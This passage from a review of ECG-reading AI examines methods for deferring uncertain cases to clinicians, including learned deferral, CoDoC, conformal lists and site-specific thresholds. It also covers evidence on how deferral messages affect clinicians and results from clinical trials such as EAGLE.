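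Developers can build this into training by adding "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. In its simplest form, the network learns by minimising

loss = −log p(correct diagnosis) − r × log p(defer)

where r is 1 if a clinician read that training ECG correctly and 0 if not. All the probabilities, including the one for "defer", must add up to 1, so the network has to divide them up. It lowers its loss by giving each diagnosis a share in proportion to how often that diagnosis is correct on similar ECGs, and giving "defer" a share in proportion to how often clinicians are right on them. After ideal training, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the clinician is more likely to be right than the network.

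In practice, training can fall well short of this. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested two learned methods and five based on uncertainty. They used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, rather than ECGs, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease present in about 3% of the images.

Both learned methods deferred sensibly at first, but accuracy on the remaining images began to fall once one method deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have read them correctly. Small changes to the cost setting greatly changed how much the methods deferred, and both became less reliable when the researchers blurred the images or added noise.

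Three of the uncertainty methods, including one that used only the network's ordinary score, became steadily more accurate as they deferred more cases. Repeated dropout became less accurate the more it deferred. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout at only one point near the end of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues applied it before every layer, which might explain why dropout worked so much better for them on ECGs.

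This experiment tested only half the idea, because neither learned method used clinicians' readings. One replaced r with a constant. An ideally trained network then defers whenever the probability of its top diagnosis is below that constant, which is Chow's rule again. The experiment shows that this kind of training can be fragile, but not whether a comparison with real clinicians would be worth the effort.

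### Adding a rule to a finished model

Hospitals usually buy software that they can't retrain. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinicians) works with such a fixed model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* as a small second program that uses only the model's score to determine whether to use the model's reading or defer to a clinician.

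To set up CoDoC, developers need a tuning set with the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's own reading for each case. CoDoC uses these to estimate how often clinicians are right at each score, for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where clinicians' readings give a better balance of sensitivity and specificity than the model's.

Suppose a hospital has 100 past ECGs with an AF score of about 0.62, all of which the software would label as AF. Clinicians disagreed with the label on 40 and were right about 35 of those. Deferring these 100 ECGs to the clinicians would avoid 35 false labels but miss five cases of AF. The software should defer at this score if the two errors are equally bad, but report AF if a miss is ten times as bad as a false label.

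A tuning set seldom contains enough cases at each exact score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many cut-offs would fit the tuning set equally well, and some would work badly on new patients.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on breast and chest X-rays, using decisions that clinicians had already made. In Britain, two readers check each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC chose which mammograms to send through this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% at a similar sensitivity, and clinicians had about two-thirds fewer readings to make.

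For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems. With the other two, no rule based on the score could have made a significant difference. Deferral can help only if clinicians do better than the software at some scores and worse at others. If the software's mistakes are spread evenly over its scores, or fall on the same patients as the clinicians' mistakes, the score doesn't help decide whom to trust.

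CoDoC would be harder to set up for ECGs than for mammograms. A biopsy can show whether a clinician read a mammogram correctly, but for most ECG diagnoses the reference is a cardiologist's reading. If a hospital used the same reading as both the clinician's answer and the truth, the clinician would always appear to be right and CoDoC would defer far too often. The hospital would need a separate panel of experts to provide the reference diagnoses. It would also need readings that clinicians made without seeing the software's diagnosis, which rules out most ordinary over-reads.

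### Lists with a controlled error rate

With conformal methods, a hospital first chooses the error rate it is willing to accept. The software then lists possible diagnoses for each ECG instead of giving only one. The list is short when the ECG is clear and longer when it is not. The hospital can let the software handle ECGs with short lists and send the rest to a clinician.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, apply one such method to 23 ECG diagnoses. The list contains every diagnosis whose score is at least t. To choose t, they use n calibration ECGs that played no part in training. They calculate the share of each patient's true diagnoses that the list leaves out, average it over all n ECGs to get L(t), and pick the highest t for which

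n/(n + 1) × L(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of missed diagnoses that the hospital accepts. The term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin, equivalent to assuming that the list for one further ECG misses everything. For α = 10%, the average share missed on 999 calibration ECGs can be at most 9.9%. On 19 ECGs it can be at most 5.3%, and with fewer than nine no threshold qualifies.

The method kept close to its targets on new ECGs from the same dataset:

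| Accepted share of missed diagnoses | Share actually missed | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 4.13 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 2.92 |
| 20% | 20.1% | 1.95 |

These lists contain many false diagnoses. The test ECGs averaged about 1.4 true diagnoses, so more than half of the entries at the 10% setting must have been wrong. Pham and colleagues tried to shorten the lists by looking up the ten most similar training ECGs and favouring diagnoses that those patients had. This reduced the average length only from 2.92 to 2.86 diagnoses and raised F1 from 0.568 to 0.574.

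The guarantee holds only on average across all patients and diagnoses, so the lists could miss every case of a rare but dangerous condition and still meet the target. Pham and colleagues leave separate targets for each diagnosis to future work. The guarantee also depends on new ECGs coming from the same kind of patients and machines as the calibration ECGs, so a hospital can't assume that another hospital's threshold will work for its own patients.

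Pham and colleagues also simulated deferral. They ranked ECGs by a credibility score that is high when the list is short, similar ECGs support every entry and the recording has no known quality problem. The software would read the most credible ECGs and hand back the rest. The share of missed diagnoses was low among the few most credible ECGs, but it averaged 9.5% over all levels of coverage. It was 10.0% when the software read everything, and deferring at random would have given about the same, so the ranking was only slightly better than chance overall. The ranking also relied on quality notes from the dataset, which a hospital would have to replace with its own check for noise.

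Conformal methods can also sort patients into high risk, low risk and uncertain. In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs*, Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues (2025) applied three versions to a heart attack model, with thresholds meant to keep errors below 10%. Without deferral, the model's AUROC was 0.923. One version marked 15.2% of ECGs as uncertain and raised the AUROC on the rest to 0.932, and another marked 13.3% and raised it to 0.943. The third marked the most, 22.7%, but the AUROC fell to 0.861, so deferring more ECGs does not always improve performance on the rest.

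### What data does each method need?

| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Labelled local ECGs to check that scores match real frequencies, and an estimate of what errors and reviews cost |
| Repeated dropout | A network with dropout that they can run many times, and labelled ECGs to set a threshold |
| Ensemble | The training data and enough computing power to train several networks, and labelled ECGs to set a threshold |
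| Learning to defer | Training ECGs with both a true diagnosis and a clinician's separate reading |
| CoDoC | A smaller set with the model's score, the true diagnosis and a clinician's separate reading |
| Conformal methods | Labelled ECGs that the network has not trained on, from the patients and machines it will serve |

Dropout and ensembles can be combined with the other methods because they only estimate uncertainty. All six approaches need labelled ECGs, and the results depend heavily on whether those ECGs come from the hospital that will use the software.

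### The same threshold at three sites

Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, tested a rejection threshold on ECGs from new hospitals. They trained 15 networks on Chinese ECGs to recognise nine classes, including AF and normal rhythm, and measured how much the networks' scores varied on each ECG. They set the threshold so that the ensemble would reject the 15% of training ECGs on which the scores varied most. Then they applied it to new ECGs from the same Chinese dataset, from the US state of Georgia and from Germany.

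The ensemble rejected 20.7% of the new Chinese ECGs, 38.5% of the American ones and 31.7% of the German ones. The table shows what these rates would mean for a working day with 1,000 ECGs at each site. The numbers of misread ECGs are estimates based on the rates that Barandas and colleagues report.

| | China (home) | Georgia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs handed back | 207 | 385 | 317 |
| Of these, ECGs the software would have misread | about 115 | about 230 | about 215 |
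| ECGs the software reads | 793 | 615 | 683 |
| Of these, ECGs it misreads | about 85 | about 120 | about 175 |
| F1 without deferral | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| F1 on the ECGs it reads | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.795 |

A manager who expected 150 reviews a day would get 385 in Georgia. If each review took two minutes, that would be nearly 13 hours of a cardiologist's time instead of five.

Deferral improved F1 at all three sites, by 0.06 at the home site and by about 0.10 at the other two. But the software still misclassified about one in four of the German ECGs it did not hand back, compared with one in nine at the home site, so the higher rejection rate made up for only part of the loss in accuracy. Clinicians would also have spent time on many ECGs that the software had classified correctly, including about 155 of the 385 it handed back in Georgia.

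The threshold probably worked so badly on the American and German ECGs for several reasons. Half of those ECGs showed at least one condition outside the nine classes. The sites also used labels differently. In the German data, the label for a normal ECG had been merged with one that meant only a normal rhythm, and F1 was just 0.559 before Barandas and colleagues restricted the data to ECGs with a comparable label. Even on ECGs from the original source, the rejection rate was higher than planned, perhaps because the networks' outputs varied less on ECGs they had already trained on. Setting the threshold on ECGs held back from training would avoid this problem.

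Barandas and colleagues also tested ECGs that showed only unfamiliar diseases. The ensemble rejected 63.4% of those with heart attacks and 66.6% of those with enlarged or thickened heart chambers. It classified the rest, but could not have done so correctly because neither disease was among its options. If 100 of the day's 1,000 ECGs were like this, about 35 would come back with a reading that missed the disease. A stricter threshold would reject more of them, but would also send clinicians more ECGs that the software could have read correctly.

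The best measure of uncertainty also differed between sites. The top score was best at ranking readings by reliability on the Chinese ECGs, but measures of disagreement between networks did better on the American and German ones. A developer who tested at only one site might therefore choose a measure that works less well at others.

### Newer results for atrial fibrillation

Newer ensembles need much less computing, but they have the same trouble with unfamiliar data. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, compared 11 methods on recordings from Holter monitors, which patients wear for a day or more. The software divided each recording into ten-second segments and labelled each segment as AF or not.

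A packed ensemble, which fits four small networks inside one, performed best on new patients from the dataset used for training. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above 99%, and its calibration error was 0.007, compared with 0.230 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network was right about 93% of the time, so its confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most seven percentage points on average. If the 0.230 is correct, the network must have been mostly underconfident, which would make it defer too often, although Rahman and colleagues describe it as overconfident.

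Rahman and colleagues then had each method reject any segment on which its confidence was below a cut-off, and raised the cut-off in steps from 0.55 to 0.95. Performance improved as the cut-off rose. The packed ensemble was among the methods that rejected the fewest segments, which Rahman and colleagues consider an advantage.

On another dataset, the packed ensemble's specificity fell from 99.4% to 58.1%, the lowest of all the methods, while the ordinary network's was 75.2%. At these rates, a full day's recording of 8,640 segments from a patient without AF would get about 3,600 false AF labels from the packed ensemble and 2,100 from the ordinary network. Rejecting few segments is an advantage only when the software is usually right. The published counts of rejected segments come from the original dataset, so they don't show how many of these false labels a cut-off would have stopped.

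The benchmark also suggests that ensembles do not need to be large. Increasing the number of networks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to 32 changed sensitivity, specificity and F1 by less than 0.003.

### Setting and checking the threshold locally

These results are a good reason to set the threshold separately at each hospital. *Simulating workload reduction* (2025), a study of software for prostate scans, similarly concludes that the best division of work between software and radiologists differs between institutions and must be calibrated at each one.

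Hospitals can also use the rejection rate as a warning. If software that should defer 15% of ECGs starts to defer 38%, something about the patients, machines or software has probably changed. Hospitals can notice this without labeling any ECGs. They can still miss a change, because software that is confidently wrong on the new ECGs would not defer more of them.

The ECGs that a classifier hands back are also useful for retraining, since a clinician has to read them anyway. Barandas and colleagues added the most uncertain American or German ECGs to the training data, 400 at a time. After they had added about 2,000, the ensemble did about as well at the new site as it had at its original one, and it improved faster than it did with ECGs chosen at random. Its performance on the Chinese ECGs did not get worse.

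A simpler arrangement lets the software give only one kind of answer. The telehealth service in Minas Gerais reads about 7,000 ECGs a day, most of them normal. In *AI-ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large-Scale Telehealth Network*, Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 2.9 million of the service's ECGs to pick out the normal ones. They tested it on 10,369 ECGs in the live service, without showing its output to the cardiologists.

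With the stricter of two thresholds, 96.8% of the ECGs that the network called normal were normal according to the cardiologists. If the network cleared 3,000 ECGs a day at that rate, about 96 of them would be abnormal. Whether that is acceptable depends on which abnormalities those ECGs show.

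## What do clinicians do when the model declines to answer?

Most estimates of how much deferral helps come from simulations. Researchers collect readings that clinicians made without AI, substitute them wherever the model defers, and count the correct answers. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC this way. The method assumes that doctors read a deferred ECG exactly as they would without AI.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that this assumption is wrong, but their results conflict on whether a deferral makes people more or less accurate. No published experiment appears to have tested the assumption with ECG readers.

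### The joint accuracy formula

If the software's reading is final whenever it gives one, then

joint accuracy = coverage × AI accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × clinician accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose the software answers on 80% of ECGs and gets 95% of those right, and defers the rest to clinicians, who get 80% right. Joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 92%. If deferral lowers the clinicians' accuracy on those ECGs to 68%, joint accuracy falls to 89.6%. On 1,000 ECGs, that means 104 errors instead of 80.

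A drop of this size could cancel the benefit of deferring. If the software would have read 70% of the deferred ECGs correctly, it would have scored 90% by reading every ECG. The simulation would show a gain of two points from deferring, but the hospital's accuracy would be slightly lower than if the software had read them all. The loss also grows with the share of ECGs deferred. At 50% coverage, the same 12-point drop would lower overall accuracy by six points instead of 2.4.

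If a clinician over-reads every ECG, the formula's first term should also change to the clinician's accuracy when shown the AI's reading. That accuracy may be lower than the AI's own.

### Withholding wrong predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The patients had acute respiratory failure, with the same three possible causes as in the group's 2023 experiment with biased models. A patient could have more than one cause, and each cause has its own treatment. The model scored each cause separately, much as an ECG classifier scores several diagnoses.

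Each clinician treated three patients on paper without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was mostly wrong about at least one cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. A real deferral rule would withhold far more correct predictions.

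The table covers only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points (p < 0.001). Withholding them recovered five points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Clinicians then gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they had originally, but they still missed needed treatment more often (p < 0.05). For patients who needed treatment, the deferral message did about as much harm as a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one in this illness.

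The rows come from separate statistical models and aren't quite consistent. Error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of 59% or 58%, not 55%.

The result also looks less worrying for diagnosis, the preregistered main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% when the model was wrong and 62% when it deferred. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with deferral, but the increase was not statistically significant. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison.

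Deferral still seems to have been the best of the three arrangements for overall accuracy. Only 28 of the model's 135 predictions for the study's 45 patients were withheld. On the other 107, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% in the deferral group. Weighted by the number of withheld and shown predictions, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. A simulation that assumed clinicians would do as well on the withheld predictions as they did without AI would have given 79% for deferral.

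### Does experience help?

At the end of the survey, 78 clinicians reported having used a decision support tool in their practice, and 181 reported that they had not. Among those who had, treatment accuracy on the difficult conditions was 61% without AI, 52% with the wrong predictions and 61% when the model deferred. Their rate of missed treatment was 35% without AI and 37% with deferral. Among those who had not, accuracy was 64% without AI, 52% with the wrong predictions and 55% with deferral, and the rate of missed treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral.

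The researchers did not test whether the two groups differed by more than chance. The experienced clinicians were also older, and more of them were men and more were physicians. Their profession probably doesn't explain the result, because physicians overall recovered only 2 points of accuracy when the model deferred, compared with 13 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

If experience does help, it may have to be experience with deferral. Most doctors have used ECG machines that print a diagnosis, but a machine that always prints one gives them no practice in handling cases where it declines to.

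### Is a blank read as "no disease"?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. To try to prevent this, the researchers had required clinicians, before seeing any deferrals, to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians may have understood this rule but not applied it to each patient. Alternatively, conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than those without one.

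The data only partly fit the explanation that clinicians read each deferral as "no disease". If they had, they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but they gave about the same number. Their false-positive diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%, as expected, but that could be due to chance.

Older evidence from mammography shows that clinicians can be reassured when software marks nothing. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Their test set included nine cancers on which the software had placed no marks. Readers who had the software recalled these patients for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a different group without it.

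The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the readers with software also did somewhat worse on cancers the software had marked correctly (81% compared with 90%). Part of the 25-point gap may therefore reflect differences between the readers in each group. But readers could reasonably have found an unmarked mammogram reassuring. The software caught most cancers in ordinary use and placed about two marks per case, so the absence of marks was some evidence against cancer.

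When an ECG report leaves out a diagnosis, it usually means that the score for that diagnosis was below the threshold. The omission becomes ambiguous if the software can also defer on single diagnoses. If a noisier recording had lowered the 74-year-old man's AF score from 0.93 to 0.6, the software would have deferred on AF. It would still have been confident that he had a right bundle branch block, so the report would have listed only the block. His doctor couldn't have told this report from one that had ruled out AF, and the man might have gone without treatment to prevent a stroke.

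The report should therefore distinguish "absent" from "not assessed". That may not be enough, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw an explicit message and still missed more treatments. The software could instead require the doctor to enter a rhythm before signing the report, though this would need testing.

Doctors already scrutinise some ECGs more than others. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai were more likely to change the software's draft when the heart rate was abnormal or the QRS complex was long. It is unclear whether they would notice as readily a diagnosis the draft left open.

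### What should the message say?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared ways of telling people about a deferral, though not in medicine. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. The researchers selected the photographs so that the model's hidden prediction was right on half, and showed 20 with each kind of message.

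| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculations from the published averages. People were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not know its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that telling people about the deferral made them concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took.

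Compared with no message, showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model had misclassified and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. People and the model had difficulty with many of the same photographs, so a correct prediction often matched what people already thought, while a wrong one could sway them when they were unsure. The same could happen with ECGs if noise that causes software errors also makes the ECG harder for the doctor to read.

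These results seem to contradict Jabbour and colleagues, who found that a deferral notice did some harm. They point to a difference in the tasks. The people looking at photographs answered one question and got either a full prediction or none, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions and had to fill in the rest. An ECG classifier could create either situation, by deferring on the whole trace because of noise or by giving five diagnoses and leaving the sixth open. If the difference in tasks explains the results, deferring on the whole trace would be safer than leaving one diagnosis open.

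Other explanations are possible. The wildlife experiment compared photographs with messages to photographs without them, but people saw the two kinds mixed together, so it did not truly test working without AI. Half of the photographs contained an animal, so people could have made fewer false alarms and more misses with no change in accuracy. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same message would work best in every setting.

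People may not always need to know that an AI is handing cases to them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI handed them selected cases, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

### Ways to hand over an ECG

Some clinicians would welcome software that indicates when it is uncertain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Software can be designed to indicate uncertainty in several ways. The table applies each one to the 70-year-old woman whose extra atrial beats gave her an AF score of 0.62.

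| Design | What her doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Withhold the reading | "Atrial fibrillation: not assessed" |
| Mark it as uncertain | "Possible atrial fibrillation, low confidence" |
| Give the reason | "Atrial fibrillation: not assessed, noise may hide P waves" |
| Reorder the worklist | Her ECG near the top of the queue, without a reading |

Marking the reading as uncertain preserves the most information, but the doctor still sees a label that is wrong in this case. In the closest test, the wildlife message that combined the deferral with the prediction did about three points worse than the deferral notice alone. A mammography study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, showed radiologists how certain the software was, but only together with a heatmap, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

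Knowing why the model declined to answer could help the doctor decide what to do next. *Second opinion needed* argues that medical models should be able to abstain so that clinicians can seek more expertise or collect more data. For example, the doctor might repeat the ECG if the recording was noisy, or consult a specialist if the pattern was unusual.

In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, cardiologists sorted inconclusive recordings by likely cause, looking for conduction delays, extra beats, pacemaker signals and artefacts such as noise. Software could use similar categories in its deferral messages if it could identify them reliably. The cardiologists were blinded when they judged the rhythms, so the study can't show how a deferral notice would have affected them.

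Reordering the worklist avoids suggesting a diagnosis, but a doctor may still infer something from an ECG's place in the queue. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system in Germany's breast screening programme. The software tags clearly normal examinations, leaves the others unclassified, and raises an alert if a radiologist dismisses an examination it rates as highly suspicious.

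Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert. In this system, a missing tag meant that the software had not found the examination clearly normal, which gave radiologists a reason to look longer. They might have spent longer on untagged examinations anyway, since normal ones are usually easier to read. The researchers could not measure how long radiologists took when reading without AI.

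Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, and the alerts may account for some of the gain, so the figures don't show how much the tags helped. Still, the design suggests that ECG reports could avoid ambiguous blanks by labeling confident negatives as well as positives.

Software can also filter the worklist so that cardiologists see only some of the ECGs. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* describes a screening study in which 2,141 people recorded 162,515 ECGs. An algorithm found no abnormalities in 603 people, and a nurse ruled out possible AF in another 1,348. Two cardiologists received the ECGs of the remaining 190.

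The two cardiologists could choose from the same 15,258 recordings, but one assigned diagnoses to 1,996 and the other to 4,411. A simulation that treats "the clinician" as a fixed source of answers would miss this difference. For some deferred ECGs, the result may depend on whether a particular cardiologist chooses to label them.

### Guided deferral

In guided deferral, the software passes a case to a clinician along with arguments for and against a diagnosis. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) presents such a system, which uses a language model to check reports of spinal MRI scans for narrowing around the nerves. For an uncertain case, the system gives the best argument that the condition is present, the best argument that it is absent, a short conclusion and a probability.

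For the woman's ECG, the reason for AF might be that the gaps between beats vary, and the reason against it might be that some QRS complexes have a small bump before them. This would point her doctor to the P waves, which could settle whether she has AF. The display would also give AF a probability of 62%, so her doctor would see that the model's output favours AF in a case where that output is unreliable.

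Strong and colleagues tested the system on 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders. The participants judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain, about 5% of the test set. They answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. They could then change their answer.

Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They changed their answers at different rates when the model was right and when it was wrong, and Strong and colleagues report that the guidance helped them reach the correct decision in both cases. This is more encouraging than the wildlife result, where showing the model's prediction did harm.

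However, as in Siena, participants who received help also got a second chance to answer, and they could tell from the help's appearance that the model disagreed with them. A group told only of the disagreement would have shown whether the arguments themselves mattered. Participants also had no chance to correct mistakes they shared with the model. They were interpreting another doctor's written report, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well guidance would help someone examine a noisy trace.

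### Learning from how people respond

Instead of assuming how clinicians will respond, developers can measure it and use the results to decide when to show a reading. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose estimating the following for each kind of case:

value of showing = people's error rate without the information − their error rate with it

The software shows the information only if this value is positive. If it can show the information for only a limited share of cases, it chooses those with the highest values. Suppose doctors misread 30% of ECGs with a certain rhythm problem on their own and 20% with the AI's reading. The value is 10 percentage points, so the software should show the reading. If they misread 20% of ECGs with subtle ST changes on their own and 26% with the AI's reading, the value is −6 points, and the software should withhold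 it.

This rule can favour showing a reading that is often wrong if doctors are good at spotting its mistakes, or withholding one that is usually right if doctors seldom need it and its few errors mislead them. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would not account for how doctors use the reading.

In two experiments outside medicine, Giacchetta and colleagues compared their method with letting people choose when to see the information. Their method did better in some conditions and about as well in others. Their analysis suggests that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it, which may have limited the method's gain.

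To use this method for ECGs, developers would need doctors to read similar traces with and without the AI's reading. Those who don't get the reading should see the same deferral message that the finished software would show. If they worked with no AI at all, the estimates would again depend on the assumption that a deferral doesn't change how doctors read.

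## What has happened when clinicians used ECG AI with real patients?

Laboratory experiments measure how accurately clinicians read test ECGs. At work, a clinician who gets an AI reading also has to decide whether to order a scan, call a specialist or do nothing, often with other patients waiting. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a 2025 systematic review, found only 11 prospective trials of ECG AI. In the randomised trials, alerts have led to more diagnoses, faster treatment of heart attacks and, in one trial, fewer deaths. Several often-quoted comparisons of AI with clinicians are not trials of this kind, because the AI did not change any patient's treatment.

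### Alerts for a weak heart

The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested a network that predicts a low ejection fraction. The trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to work as usual. The teams' 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and had ECGs as part of routine care.

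In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) write that a positive result triggered an email suggesting that the clinician consider an echocardiogram. They add that a report in the patient's record gave the result, a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* confirms that clinicians decided whether to order the scan, but those who neither ordered it nor gave a reason for declining got reminders.

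The software also ran on the ECGs of patients in usual care, but their clinicians did not see the results, so the table can compare patients with positive results across the two groups. A diagnosis here means an ejection fraction of 50% or less, found within 90 days.

| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result who had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Patients with a positive result who got a new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% |
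| All patients who had an echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients who got a new diagnosis | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Half of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram, but judging by usual care, 38% would have had one without the alert. The alert therefore led to an extra scan for only 11 or 12 flagged patients in 100, and five of them got a diagnosis of low ejection fraction that would otherwise have been missed. If every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram, about 43% of the extra scans found the condition, compared with 38% of the scans that clinicians ordered for flagged patients under usual care. Since the extra scans found it at least as often, further scans would probably have found it in some of the flagged patients who went without one.

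Judging from the figures, about 17% of patients with a negative result in each group had an echocardiogram, so there is no sign that clinicians skipped scans because of a negative result.

The gain across all patients, five extra diagnoses per 1,000, probably slightly overstates the software's effect. Flagged patients made up 6% of the total, so they can account for only about three of the five. The others came from patients the software had not flagged, which suggests chance or differences between the care teams.

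### Why did clinicians ignore half the alerts?

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared the 41 clinicians who followed EAGLE's recommendations most often with the other 124. These "high adopters" ordered the recommended scan at least 64.3% of the time, according to Cardiovascular Business. They found a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the other clinicians.

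If the low adopters had skipped only the false alarms, they would have found about as many cases as the high adopters. But the two groups may have had different patients. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that high adopters tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, while age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference. A clinician whose patients have several serious illnesses may have better reasons not to order a scan. Mayo Clinic ran the trial, holds a patent on the technology and may profit from it.

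Barry and colleagues spoke to 29 of the clinicians, drawn from the five teams that had ordered the scan most often and the five that had ordered it least often. Both groups had much the same complaints. Some alerts concerned patients with known heart disease, and after a few of these, one clinician "started almost disregarding" them. Others concerned patients with a more urgent problem, such as cancer. The emails arrived between visits, so acting on one could mean an unplanned half-hour phone call. Sometimes another department had ordered the ECG, and the primary care clinician did not know who should follow it up.

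Few of these complaints were about whether the network had read the ECG correctly, so a better explanation of its reading would not have resolved most of them. Some clinicians said they could not explain deep learning to patients, and one disliked phoning someone about possible heart failure "because a computer said so". Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*, had developed the report with input from several groups of physicians. But clinicians rarely opened it once they had the email, so an explanation placed there would have reached few of them.

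The same kind of alert had a different effect on hospital wards. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a randomised trial with inpatients and found no difference in the number of echocardiograms or deaths. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors on these non-cardiology wards responded to alerts by consulting cardiologists more often, and that the echocardiograms found more disease. The review adds that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show whether earlier diagnosis keeps patients out of hospital or helps them live longer.

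A smaller trial of 1,232 patients combined ECG AI with an AI-enabled stethoscope to screen for peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart around childbirth. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that screening found a weakly pumping heart in 4.1% of patients, compared with 2.0% in standard care, or roughly 25 cases against 12. Because the trial tested the two tools together, it cannot show how many of these cases the ECG alone would have found.

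### Warnings that a patient may die

The strongest result for patients comes from a trial in Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 15,965 emergency patients and inpatients, treated by 39 physicians, to have their ECGs read with or without AI alerts. *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*, a conference abstract on the trial, describes the alert as a report in the patient's record, plus a warning message if the patient was at high risk. Patients were considered high risk if they scored higher than 95% of a comparison group from the general population, and about 10% of the hospital patients did.

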